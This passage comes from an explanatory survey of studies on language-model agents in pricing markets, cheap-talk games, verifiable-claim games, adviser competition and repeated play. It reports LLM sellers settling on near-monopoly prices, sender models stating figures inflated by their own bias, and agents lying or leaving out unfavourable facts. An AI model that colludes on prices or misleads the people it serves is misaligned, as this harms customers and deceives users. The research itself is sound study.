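To find out which part of the design mattered, the researchers changed one feature at a time in the market with differentiated goods. Asking for a probability distribution instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the increase over the competitive price, and so did replacing the raw record with a summary. Making both changes lowered prices further. With the full summary design, prices were 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Each version had just five runs, and the results varied widely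 when the sellers had less information, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

The agents' notes fit this explanation. Raw-history sellers mentioned their rival's behaviour, price wars or similar concerns in 94% of their notes, compared with 34% for summary sellers that updated every 25 rounds. A seller that can't see its rival's price can observe only that its product has stopped selling at a high price. It then tries a lower price, and when both sellers do this, prices fall.

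Firms would have a reason to adopt either design. Against four standard learners, summary sellers took 71% to 72% of the combined profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting rivals that were still exploring. One raw-history seller faced a simple rule that raised its price a step after any sale and lowered it a step after a round without one. From round three, the language model matched the rule's price. Splitting the market counted as a sale for the rule, so it kept raising its price until both reached the ceiling in round 21. Raw-history sellers did worse against some faster learners. One such learner, which could calculate the profit from every price, priced just below the language model and took 71% of the combined profit.

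### When one seller holds the price up

When two sellers have different designs, one may keep its price high while the other profits by undercutting it. Bichler and colleagues paired a raw-history seller with a summary seller that updated every round and, in this run, could also see its rival's prices. After about 45 unsettled rounds, both moved to the top of the price range. In the last 100 rounds, the raw-history seller always charged 0.36. The summary seller matched that price in two thirds of those rounds and charged one step less in the rest, taking the whole market each time it undercut.

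The undercutter earned 66% of the profit, but the other seller had a reason to tolerate the undercutting. It earned an average of about 87 a round, whereas two sellers that split the market at a price of 0.126 would earn 13 each. Customers gained almost nothing from the undercutting because the average price was still 0.356.

In another run, the summary seller couldn't see its rival's prices. It learned from its own sales that high prices still worked and raised its price, usually to a little below its rival's. The raw-history seller occasionally cut its price to win customers back, then returned to the top. Bichler and colleagues call this cycle "anchor-and-harvest". The average price fell to 0.26, still far above the competitive range, so hiding sellers' prices from each other doesn't help customers much if one seller keeps returning to a high price. These were single runs, and other combinations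 ended differently. Prices fell to roughly the competitive level in markets with three sellers of mixed designs, while four raw-history sellers all ended at the ceiling.

Lee found a similar division between leaders and followers in a larger experiment, with 20 runs of each market. Four sellers of differentiated goods used small, inexpensive models from Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI. The index in the table is 0 when profits are at the competitive level and 1 when they match a monopolist's.

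| Sellers in the market | Average index |
|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 |
| One of each | 0.02 |

Putting different models in the same market did not reliably lower profits. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05 for four sellers. Prices then fell, but Gemini stopped at a higher price than the others, which usually helped the other sellers more than Gemini. In Lee's comparison within mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Once prices had settled, Gemini cut its own price in response to only about one in five new undercuts.

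A low index doesn't always mean low prices. The GPT sellers charged 2.62 on average, which was so far above the monopoly price that many customers bought nothing. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices settled at the opening price of 3.00, which gave the sellers less than half the competitive profit. The sellers described this in their notes as stable cooperation, although they and their customers would have been better off with lower prices.

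### Patience and other differences

Keppo and colleagues studied what happens when sellers value the future differently. In their model, each seller uses grim trigger and keeps to a high price only if its discount factor is at least

(D − C)/(D − N),

where C is the profit when both charge the high price, D is what a seller gets by undercutting once, and N is the profit when both compete. With the earlier figures for differentiated goods, D is 0.41, C is 0.34 and N is 0.22, so the threshold is about 0.4. If the rival notices a price cut only with probability ρ, the denominator becomes D − C + ρ(C − N). At ρ = 0.5, the threshold rises to more than one half. Both sellers must be patient enough, so one impatient seller can prevent a high price.

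The researchers tested these predictions on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds in each condition. They set each seller's patience by stating a discount factor in the prompt, 0.95 for patient sellers and 0 for impatient ones.

| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price of 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | about 0% |
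| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, only one sees the other's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Patient language model and a Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Both patient, one with a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |

Differences between sellers in patience, information and learning method reduced the high prices, but a difference in model size barely did. The larger model set a price and the smaller one gradually learned to follow it. When only one seller could see the other's prices, the uninformed seller stayed near 1.60 and did not respond to its rival's attempts to raise prices. The informed seller then undercut it.

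Keppo and colleagues also report that prices get closer to the competitive level as sellers are added, from 36% above it with three sellers to 11% with four and 3% with five. But they used the competitive price for two sellers in all three comparisons. In the same demand model, the competitive price falls to about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Measured against these figures, prices were about 46%, 23% and 15% above the competitive level. Three sellers charged 2.00, which is exactly the monopoly price for three products. Five sellers still charged more than the competitive price, even though they never settled on a common price.

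The effect of differences between sellers also depends on the model. With GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers charged 57% above the competitive price. Pairing a patient seller with an impatient one reduced this only to 36%, and giving sellers unequal information reduced it to 42%. Two impatient sellers charged 1.05, barely above cost, even though either could have earned more immediately by raising its price.

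### Warnings, damages and new sellers

Garra tested three remedies on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers with differentiated goods: a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market, a simulated regulator that charged damages for high prices, and a third seller that picked random prices around 1.47. The sellers used the two prompts from Fish and colleagues' study, and each combination had seven runs.

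| Remedy | Average price, profit-protecting prompt | Average price, experimental prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Random new seller | 1.33 | 1.29 |

With the prompt that protects profits, the warning removed more than half of the excess over the competitive price of 1.47, and the damages removed most of it. With the other prompt, prices were already below the competitive level, so there was no excess to remove.

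The damages worked even though nobody explained them to the sellers. In each round, the regulator subtracted φX from a seller's profit, where φ is the probability of detection and X is the seller's accumulated overcharge. Both grow when prices stay above the competitive level. The sellers saw only their reduced profits, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they had recognised a penalty.

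Garra did not test fixed fines. The design draws on a 2005 theory by the economist Joseph Harrington. In that theory, fixed fines alone don't change the price a cartel eventually settles on, because they don't grow with the overcharge. Damages do lower that price, and they lower it more when the cartel must pay a larger multiple of the harm or when detection is more likely.

Adding the random seller had the largest effect, pushing prices below the new competitive benchmark of 1.38 even though that seller wasn't trying to undercut anyone. Part of the drop comes from having an extra competitor, and a regulator can't easily create a firm willing to set prices at random.

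Telling agents in the prompt not to collude has had mixed results. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, the price charged by patient pairs fell from 2.31 to 1.04, again close to cost. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied language model sellers in Cournot markets, where firms choose quantities. According to Lee, outside enforcement reduced collusion in those markets, but a ban in the prompt did not. Firms also have little reason to add an instruction that reduces their profit so much, and a regulator would struggle to check that they had added it.

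Restricting what sellers know about each other is another option. The US Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage targeted the use of competitors' nonpublic information in pricing algorithms, and Keppo and colleagues think their results on unequal information support that approach. But many online prices are public, and Bichler and colleagues found that prices in their anchored market stayed high even when one seller couldn't see the other's price. They recommend testing the whole pricing system against different rivals and with different information, since the prompt and the model alone don't determine the price.

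Damages that grow with the overcharge look more promising than warnings, but they require a regulator to know what the competitive price would have been. Garra's simulated regulator could calculate that price from the demand formula, but a real regulator would have to estimate it from a market where prices may already be too high.

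## How much can an agent learn from one that wants something else?

An agent can usually learn something from a better-informed agent with a different goal, but not everything that agent knows. In the standard theory, the informed agent can credibly convey a rough range but not an exact figure, and the ranges get wider the more the two goals differ. Language models mostly give exact figures instead and shift them in their own favour, so an agent that knows the size of the shift can learn a great deal.

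### Why exact figures lose their meaning

The standard model comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows a number ω, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and sends a cheap-talk message about it to a receiver. The receiver then chooses an action a and loses (a − ω)², so it wants a to equal ω. The sender loses (a − ω − b)², so it wants a to exceed ω by b, its bias.

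Suppose a roofer's agent knows ω, the share of a roof that needs replacing, and a homeowner's agent decides how much to order. The roofer would like the order to exceed the damage by 12 percentage points (b = 0.12). If the homeowner's agent took every figure at face value, the roofer's agent would report 40% damage as 52%. If the homeowner's agent expected this and subtracted 12 points, the roofer's agent would do better to report 64%. As long as the receiver can work out ω exactly from the message, the sender gains by sending the message for a higher ω, so no equilibrium can have messages that always reveal ω exactly.

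A vaguer code can give the sender a reason to be honest. Suppose the sender says only whether ω is below or above some boundary t. With squared losses, the receiver's best response is the middle of the reported range, so it chooses a₁ = t/2 after "low" and a₂ = (1 + t)/2 after "high". A false "high" now raises the action so much that it can overshoot what the sender wants.

The code holds only if a sender whose number is exactly t is indifferent between the two messages. If it preferred "high", so would senders just below the boundary, and they would use the wrong message. Indifference means that the action this sender wants, t + b, lies midway between the two on offer:

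t + b = (a₁ + a₂)/2 = (1 + 2t)/4.

For b = 0.12 this gives t = 0.26, and the receiver acts at 0.13 or 0.63. The sender at the boundary wants 0.38, which is 0.25 from each. If 20% of the roof is damaged, the roofer wants an order of 32%. An order of 13% is 19 points too small and an order of 63% is 31 points too large. The smaller order is closer to what the roofer wants, so the roofer's agent truthfully reports low damage.

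With more intervals, the same condition applies at every boundary. Putting the midpoints of neighbouring intervals into it gives

tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ = (tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁) + 4b,

so each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest has length ℓ₁, the lengths of N intervals add up to Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ₁ has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

2bN(N − 1) < 1.

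*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that every equilibrium of the game takes this interval form. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the most informative equilibrium for four levels of bias. The last row follows from the same formula.

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Boundaries | Receiver's average squared error |
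|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.0833 |

Low claims are more precise than high ones because the sender has less reason to make them falsely.

The receiver's distrust also hurts the sender. In every equilibrium, the receiver's average action is 0.5, the average of ω, because its beliefs are correct on average. The sender therefore never gets the upward shift it wants, and its average loss is the receiver's error plus b², or 0.0496 at b = 0.12. If the sender could commit to reporting ω exactly, it would lose only b², or 0.0144.

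There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information. If the receiver ignores all messages, the sender gains nothing by making them informative, and if they contain no information, the receiver is right to ignore them. In some games, this is the only equilibrium. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) gives two examples, zero-sum games and games where the sender wants the same action whatever the truth is. A sales agent that wants every customer to buy, whether or not the product suits them, can't persuade a rational customer with words alone.

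### What learning agents arrive at

In simulations, simple learners usually do much better than babbling, though Garrido-Merchán warns that training can end that way. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, let a sender and a receiver learn from their own payoffs, with six possible values of ω and no memory of earlier rounds. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias. All the runs settled, most of them at a Nash equilibrium, and the messages became less informative as the bias grew.

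At intermediate levels of bias, the pairs reached either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. They dropped to the less informative one slightly before the most informative one ceased to exist, when the sender was nearly indifferent between the two. More exploration during training made pairs more likely to reach an equilibrium.

A receiver that adapts faster can prevent the exchange from settling. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) paired a Q-learning sender with a receiver that always knows the sender's current strategy and responds to it optimally. Their motivating example is a rental platform whose software suggests prices to hosts. When the two sides want the same thing, the sender escapes babbling even if it starts there. With 21 possible values of ω, the messages delivered at least 98% of the benefit of perfect information.

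Communication was still imperfect because the sender sometimes picked a message at random to explore. The receiver allowed for this by acting a little closer to the average than the message suggested. The sender then learned to exaggerate to make up for this, and ended up using the same messages for different values at the extremes.

Calvano and colleagues prove that no equilibrium is stable if exploration is rare and the sender's bias exceeds half the distance between neighbouring values of ω. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender used fixed messages for the highest values and kept changing which messages it used for the rest. At each lower value, it learned to send the message that belonged to a slightly higher one. It then sent the lowest value's message only in random experiments, so the receiver came to treat that message as a sign of an average value. The sender then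 started using it for middling values, and the process continued.

Both sides earned more during this cycle than in the best equilibrium, as the two agents in Shapley's game did. The code kept changing, but at any moment it revealed nearly all of the sender's information. The receiver was assumed to be able to read it at all times, which is a strong assumption. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a receiver that lagged behind the sender would learn less, and that communication might collapse into babbling.

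### What language models say

Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight language models in the sender's position. They told each model the value of ω, its bias and both payoff rules, and asked for one short message. They used five levels of bias, including zero, and 200 values of ω. The prompt was neutral, told the model to maximise its own payoff, or stressed honesty. With later additions, they collected 39,569 messages.

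A message's score is the share of the uncertainty about ω that it removes, from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. The models' averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages.

| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Models' average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

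The models typically reported the true value plus their bias. With a true value ω of 0.40 and a bias of 0.12, a model would report "0.52". At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of this sum. Telling a model to maximise its payoff rather than be honest made almost no difference.

Whether such a message is harmless depends on the receiver. The study's receiver was a statistical decoder fitted to pairs of messages and true values. It had learned to subtract the bias, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. A person who didn't know the bias and took "0.52" literally would do what the sender wanted. Most of the models' statements were false, even though they revealed a lot of information.

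The models were also right not to play the equilibrium against this decoder. At a bias of 0.12, a fully revealing sender loses 0.0144 on average, while a sender that uses the two equilibrium intervals loses 0.0496. Using the intervals makes sense only if the receiver would distrust a more precise message. The experiment therefore can't show how these models would behave if being vague reduced the sender's loss.

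Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang as evidence that people also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. Condorelli and Furlan cite the same experiment as evidence that people reveal slightly less. The paper's title, *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, supports the first reading.

### Hints about the equilibrium

Some models could produce the equilibrium when given a hint. The researchers told each model how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has and counted how often its message named a correct interval. The four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) named one in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four almost never did. The hint reduced the information conveyed in 30 of 32 combinations of model and bias, and increased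 the sender's own loss in 29.

Naming the right intervals doesn't prove that a model worked them out, since the formula is probably in its training data. As a check, the researchers gave the models a number that was two too high, for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number and named a true equilibrium interval in 9% to 35% of its messages. The other models did so in at most 2% of theirs. GPT-5.5 mostly went along with the false number, so its success with the correct one could come from calculation or recall.

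The researchers' original decoder missed this ability because it took the first number in each message as the estimate. That works for "0.52" but turns "Interval 7" into 7 and "between 0.51 and 0.74" into 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 named the exact equilibrium intervals in 80% of its messages, yet the decoder gave it an information score of 0.17. A corrected decoder that handles each type of message separately gave 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53. The researchers also added a check that compares the text directly with the correct intervals, without using a fitted model. The main finding doesn't depend on the correction, because without a hint the models nearly always answered with a plain number.

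Each message in the benchmark was a single exchange with no feedback. A sender that learned over several rounds that the receiver always subtracts 0.12 might start adding 0.24, and the exact code would fail as in the roofing example. The learning agents had such feedback and the language models didn't, which may explain much of the difference between them.

### When the two meet again

Repetition can also make a sender more honest, if the receiver eventually finds out the truth. Suppose the homeowner's agent believes the roofer's agent until it catches a false report, and from then on the two fall back on the two-interval equilibrium. Honest reporting costs the sender 0.0144 a round. One exaggeration brings its loss to zero for a round, but it then loses 0.0496 in every later round. On the scale of a single round, honesty is better when

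0.0144 ≤ 0.0496δ,

that is, when the discount factor is at least 0.29. This is the same threat that supports cooperation under grim trigger, and it takes less patience than cooperation did in the prisoner's dilemma. But it works only if the homeowner's agent can measure the damage afterwards. If the repair destroys the evidence, the receiver can't tell when to punish.

Neither simulation allowed such threats, because the agents didn't respond to past rounds. Condorelli and Furlan think agents that did would quite possibly communicate more. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a patient receiver could train a sender to use whatever code the receiver prefers, if the sender values the future.

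Reputation matters when the receiver doesn't know the sender's bias. Suppose the homeowner's agent thinks the roofer's agent is equally likely to be always accurate or to exaggerate on half its jobs. After three accurate reports, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is always accurate from 50% to 89%. A biased agent therefore has a reason to be accurate on small jobs and exaggerate on a large one, when being believed benefits it most, so a good record on small jobs is weak evidence about the large one.

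### Claims that the receiver can check

An agent doesn't have to trust another agent that can prove its claims. Suppose a car's condition lies between 0 and 1 and the seller can prove it at no cost. If buyers assumed that a silent seller's car was average, at 0.5, every seller with a better car would show proof. The remaining silent sellers' cars would then average 0.25, so sellers above that level would show proof too, and so on, until only sellers of the very worst cars had nothing to gain by showing proof. Economists call this unraveling. It stops early if some sellers have no proof to show, because silence is then not a clear sign of a bad car.

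Most real claims can be partly checked. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces a game called MixTalk, in which a sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car. Half of the facts are verifiable, but the receiver can make only a few checks, and each one lowers its payoff. Each claim the sender makes lowers the sender's payoff, and it faces a penalty if a check exposes a lie. The receiver wants accurate estimates, while the sender wants accurate estimates of some facts and flattering estimates of others.

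Five models played every combination of the two roles, with 90 games per pairing at each size. Models that were good at persuading were not reliably good at seeing through persuasion. Kimi-K2-Thinking came a close second as a sender but fourth as a receiver, while Gemini 3 Flash came first as a receiver but fourth as a sender. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that the two skills are largely inverse. That is a strong conclusion to draw from five models, especially as GPT-4.1-mini came last in both roles.

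In the larger version of the game, no pairing of models was stable. If each side kept switching to whichever model did best against the other's current one, the choices cycled.

The researchers tested the effect of verification by having a Grok 4.1 sender play a GPT-5-mini receiver under different rules. Under cheap talk, where the receiver couldn't check anything and claims were free, the sender lied and exaggerated far more than in MixTalk. The missing checks may not be the only cause, since cheap talk also removed the cost of making claims. Under full disclosure, where the receiver automatically learned the true value of every fact the sender mentioned, lying almost disappeared, but the sender left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under full disclosure and least accurate under cheap talk, with MixTalk in between.

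Receivers also wasted checks. Grok judged claims well but verified too many of them. Mahmud and colleagues told it how often the best receivers had checked each kind of claim, and capped its budget slightly above theirs. In the larger game, its average payoff rose by 6.5%, mostly because it spent less on checking.

### Several advisers with different goals

A receiver that can't check claims may still be able to consult more than one sender. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who talks to several advisers, none of which shares the user's goals. Unlike a cheap-talk sender, each adviser commits in advance to a rule for how it will converse, much as a company fixes a model's weights before releasing it. The user knows these rules, holds the conversations and then acts.

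Let u(a, y) be the user's utility from action a when the state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be adviser i's. The key condition is that there are non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y.

Some weighted mix of the advisers' utilities must therefore be within ε of the user's. No single adviser's utility has to be that close, and the user doesn't need to know the weights.

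Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose 60% of patients need drug A and the rest need drug B. The right drug is worth 0.4 to the doctor and the wrong one is worth nothing. Each adviser cares about the patient as much as the doctor does, but also gains 0.6 whenever the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. Every patient gets one drug or the other, so the average of the advisers' utilities is always the doctor's plus 0.3, and the condition holds with ε = 0.

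| | Doctor | A's adviser | B's adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent and the doctor prescribes A | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| At least one reveals what the patient needs | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

A's adviser would rather stay silent, but B's adviser gains by speaking, so the doctor learns the truth. The advisers' average payoff rises by exactly as much as the doctor's, so at least one adviser wants to disclose whenever disclosure would help the doctor.

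The general theorem uses the same argument. Suppose a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to the best action that their combined information allows. Then in every Nash equilibrium among the misaligned advisers, the user's expected utility is within 2ε of what the aligned adviser would have provided.

Collina and colleagues also prove a version for conversations that give the user only good estimates of each action's value. The user must report its beliefs honestly. It must also choose better actions with higher probability, rather than always choosing the best one, so that small errors in the estimates don't cause large changes in behaviour. Finally, its information must overlap with the advisers', so that each side's knowledge is worth less once the other's is known. To guarantee estimates within 0.1 for two actions with 99% probability, the formula requires about 600 trillion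 rounds of conversation, although real conversations might need far fewer.

A different protocol doesn't need these assumptions about information. The user evaluates all the advisers, picks the one that would serve it best on average, and consults only that one. In equilibrium, the user again gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned adviser would provide. An adviser that dislikes the current outcome can get chosen by being more useful than the user's current choice. In the drug example, B's adviser would do this by offering full disclosure.

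### How often the condition holds

Collina and colleagues tested whether mixtures of models come closer to a user's preferences than single models do. They generated 100 rewordings of a prompt, had GPT-4.1-mini rate films with each, and compared the results with average human ratings. The best weighted mix of the ratings had 71% less squared error than the ratings from the best single prompt. The weights mattered, since a plain average did worse than the best single prompt. In a similar test on ethical judgements, the best weighted mix reduced the error by 52%, but a language model with the original prompt stood in for the human.

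These tests measure average error, but the theorems require a close fit for every action and state. A mix can have a low average error and still fail badly in the one case where all the advisers want to mislead.

The researchers also computed equilibria for small games with up to six advisers, using the protocol in which the user picks one adviser. In the worst equilibrium, the user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, but in a few cases did no better. Adding a second adviser usually improved the user's outcome significantly.

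### When competition fails

The guarantees depend on the advisers responding to each other. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and the judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The lawyers' utilities add up exactly to the judge's. But suppose each lawyer acts as though the judge heard no one else. The prosecutor then reveals nothing, because a judge without information would convict. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, along with half of the guilty ones, so the judge is indifferent when told "innocent" and acquits if ties are broken that way. The judge averages 5/3 instead of a possible 2, the same as if the judge had convicted everyone without advice.

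Competition also fails if the advisers share a bias. If A's company sponsored both advisers in the drug example, each would get 0.84 from silence and 0.76 from disclosure, so both would stay silent. Full disclosure would also be an equilibrium, since one adviser can't hide what the other reveals, but neither would gain by disclosing first. No weighting of the advisers cancels a bias they all share. With equal weights, ε is 0.3, so the guarantee only limits the doctor's loss to 0.6, which is more than the right drug is worth.

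Adding advisers helps if the new ones err in different directions. Opposite biases can cancel out, as in the original drug example, and so can independent random errors. Collina and colleagues prove that if each adviser's utility equals the user's plus independent random error, a plain average of enough advisers satisfies the condition. With ten actions, ten states and ε = 0.05, their formula gives about 1,660 advisers to be 95% sure that the average satisfies it. Models trained on similar data by similar methods probably share many of their errors, and averaging doesn't remove shared errors.

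Collina and colleagues don't analyse collusion, and their equilibrium rules out only changes that one adviser would make alone. An agreement to stay silent can't benefit every adviser in a perfectly fitting mix, because their weighted average payoff falls whenever the user's does, but side payments can change this. Suppose the right drug is worth only 0.1, A's adviser gains 0.9 from each prescription of its drug, and B's gains 0.1. Weights of 0.1 and 0.9 still fit the doctor's utility perfectly. Silence gives the advisers 0.96 and 0.06, while disclosure gives them 0.64 and 0.14. A's adviser can pay B's 0.1 to stay silent, which leaves both advisers better off than disclosure would and the doctor worse off.

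The theory also assumes that the user knows how each adviser converses and draws the right conclusions from what it says, which few people could do. It further assumes that advisers commit to a way of conversing before they see the facts. Collina and colleagues expect this second assumption to become less realistic as agents remember more and adapt over time. If an adviser can choose its message after seeing the facts, it is a cheap-talk sender again, and the theory's guarantees no longer apply.

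## Does communication make repeated play more cooperative?

Free, non-binding messages usually make language model agents cooperate more in repeated games, as long as the agents mostly mean what they write. But messages also help agents that lie, especially in groups that can't exclude a cheat from what the others produce. Both agents know the game here and send messages about what they will do next, whereas in the roofing example the sender knew a fact that the receiver didn't.

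### What a promise can change

The repeated prisoner's dilemma has many equilibria, and a message can help two agents settle on the same one. Suppose each agent chooses between grim trigger and always defecting, with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.9. On the scale of a single round, they earn:

| | Agent 2 uses grim trigger | Agent 2 always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 uses grim trigger** | 3, 3 | 0.9, 1.4 |
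| **Agent 1 always defects** | 1.4, 0.9 | 1, 1 |

Agent 1 does better with grim trigger if it thinks agent 2 is at least 6% likely to use it too, so a little reassurance is enough. At a discount factor of 0.55, that likelihood has to be at least 69%, so a believable promise matters much more.

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann objected that such a promise may convey nothing. If agent 1 plans to defect throughout, it earns 1.4 when agent 2 uses grim trigger and only 1 when agent 2 defects. It therefore benefits when agent 2 expects cooperation, just as an honest agent does. Both will send the same promise, so agent 2 can't use it to tell them apart.

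Aumann's example was a single-round game. Two players get 9 each if both choose B and 7 each if both choose A. If they differ, the player who chose A gets 8 and the other gets 0. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested three versions of this game on students in Barcelona. One player in each pair wrote down an intended choice, and then both players chose. Pairs reached the best outcome 86% of the time, compared with 13% to 21% without messages. Charness also recounts an experiment by Clark and colleagues in which both players sent messages. There, 81% promised B but only 42% chose it, up from 19% without messages.

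The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin had suspected that talk would help players cooperate in Aumann's game. A sender who promises to choose B and expects to be believed does best by keeping the promise, because B then earns 9 and A earns 8. They call such a message self-committing. A promise to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma is not self-committing, because defecting always earns more. In Charness's version of that game, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of them did. Repetition can make the promise self-committing. In the table above, agent 1 earns 3 by keeping a promise that agent 2 believes, and 1.4 by breaking it.

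Farrell also thought Aumann's objection was most convincing when the sender chose an action before writing the message. When Charness had senders choose first, their behaviour was closer to what Aumann predicted.

### Steadier play in small models

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had agents write messages before choosing an action. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in four games, which used the same payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) arranged differently in each.

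| Game | Both choose A | Both choose B | One chooses A, the other B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | 1 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| Snowdrift | 3 each | 0 each | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 each | 1 each | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| Harmony | 5 each | 0 each | A gets 3, B gets 1 |

The prompts framed each game in six ways, such as a business matter or something between friends. There were 100 pairs for every combination of model, game and framing, both with and without messages, for a total of 19,200. Each pair played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. In the message condition, each agent wrote one sentence and read the other's before either chose.

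Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. The first figure is higher than chance can explain, because an agent that chooses A with a fixed probability p, regardless of earlier rounds, switches with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%.

About 92% of silent Qwen agents and 83% of silent Granite agents switched between A and B at every opportunity. Their partners usually alternated in step with them, so both chose A in one round and both chose B in the next. Tit-for-tat can't explain this, because two tit-for-tat agents that start with the same action repeat it forever, and two that start with different actions swap them each round and never match. Lorè and colleagues note that a tendency not to repeat the last answer would produce the same pattern, but they didn't test for one. Alternating lowered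 the agents' payoffs. In Harmony, choosing A is better whatever the other agent does, yet a pair that alternates in step averages 2.5 each instead of 5.

| Model | Switching, silent | Switching, with messages | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma, silent | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% | 44% | 91% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% | 48% | 76% |
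| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% | 72% | 82% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% | 70% | 80% |

The large average drop in switching therefore comes mainly from Qwen and Granite, which behaved strangely without messages. Messages reduced their switching in every game and framing. For Gemma and Falcon, messages reduced switching in 23 of 48 combinations, made no clear difference in 20 and increased it in five. With the social framing, switching increased for Falcon in Snowdrift and Harmony and for Gemma in Stag Hunt and Harmony. With the team framing, it increased for Gemma in Stag Hunt. Nobody has explained these increases. Four of the five occurred in Stag Hunt or Harmony, where these models already chose A in roughly 86% to 93% of rounds without messages, so messages had little switching left to reduce and may have been a distraction.

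Steadier play can leave agents worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that switch between cooperating and defecting at the same time average 2 points each per round, and two that take turns defecting average 2.5. If messages led either pair to defect constantly, each agent would earn only 1 point per round, yet this measure of steadiness would show a complete success.

In this experiment, both agents cooperated in 72% of prisoner's dilemma rounds with messages, up from 42% without them, and the average payoff rose from 2.34 to 2.74. Payoffs also rose in the other three games. However, the cooperative action was always labelled A, so some of the gain could reflect a bias towards the first label.

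It is also unclear how much of the effect came from promises. The researchers replayed recorded rounds and swapped the latest message for other text. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 13 percentage points compared with no message. A few unrelated sentences, such as "Grass is green", lowered it by 7 points on their own but raised it by 8 when the prompt presented them as the partner's message. For Granite, the latest message had almost no effect, although messages cut its switching by more than 70 points over whole games. The effect in Granite probably builds up over several rounds or comes partly from the agent's own messages.

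The effect of a message also depended on the partner's last action. Gemma switched more after a selfish message than a cooperative one if the partner had just chosen A, but the reverse was true if the partner had chosen B. Gemma seems to have switched least when the message matched the partner's last action.

*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, used the same models but only in the prisoner's dilemma. Messages again made cooperation less erratic in most settings. When the researchers turned off random sampling or put 50 agents in a network, whether messages helped depended on the model.

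### Recovering from an accidental defection

Agents sometimes do things they didn't intend, and these accidents can quickly destroy cooperation. Suppose each action has a 10% chance of being reversed. Both agents then act as intended in 81% of rounds, and two agents using grim trigger have a 12% chance of still cooperating after ten rounds. After a single accident, two agents using tit-for-tat take turns punishing each other until another accident changes the pattern. An agent that could explain the first accident might prevent both outcomes.

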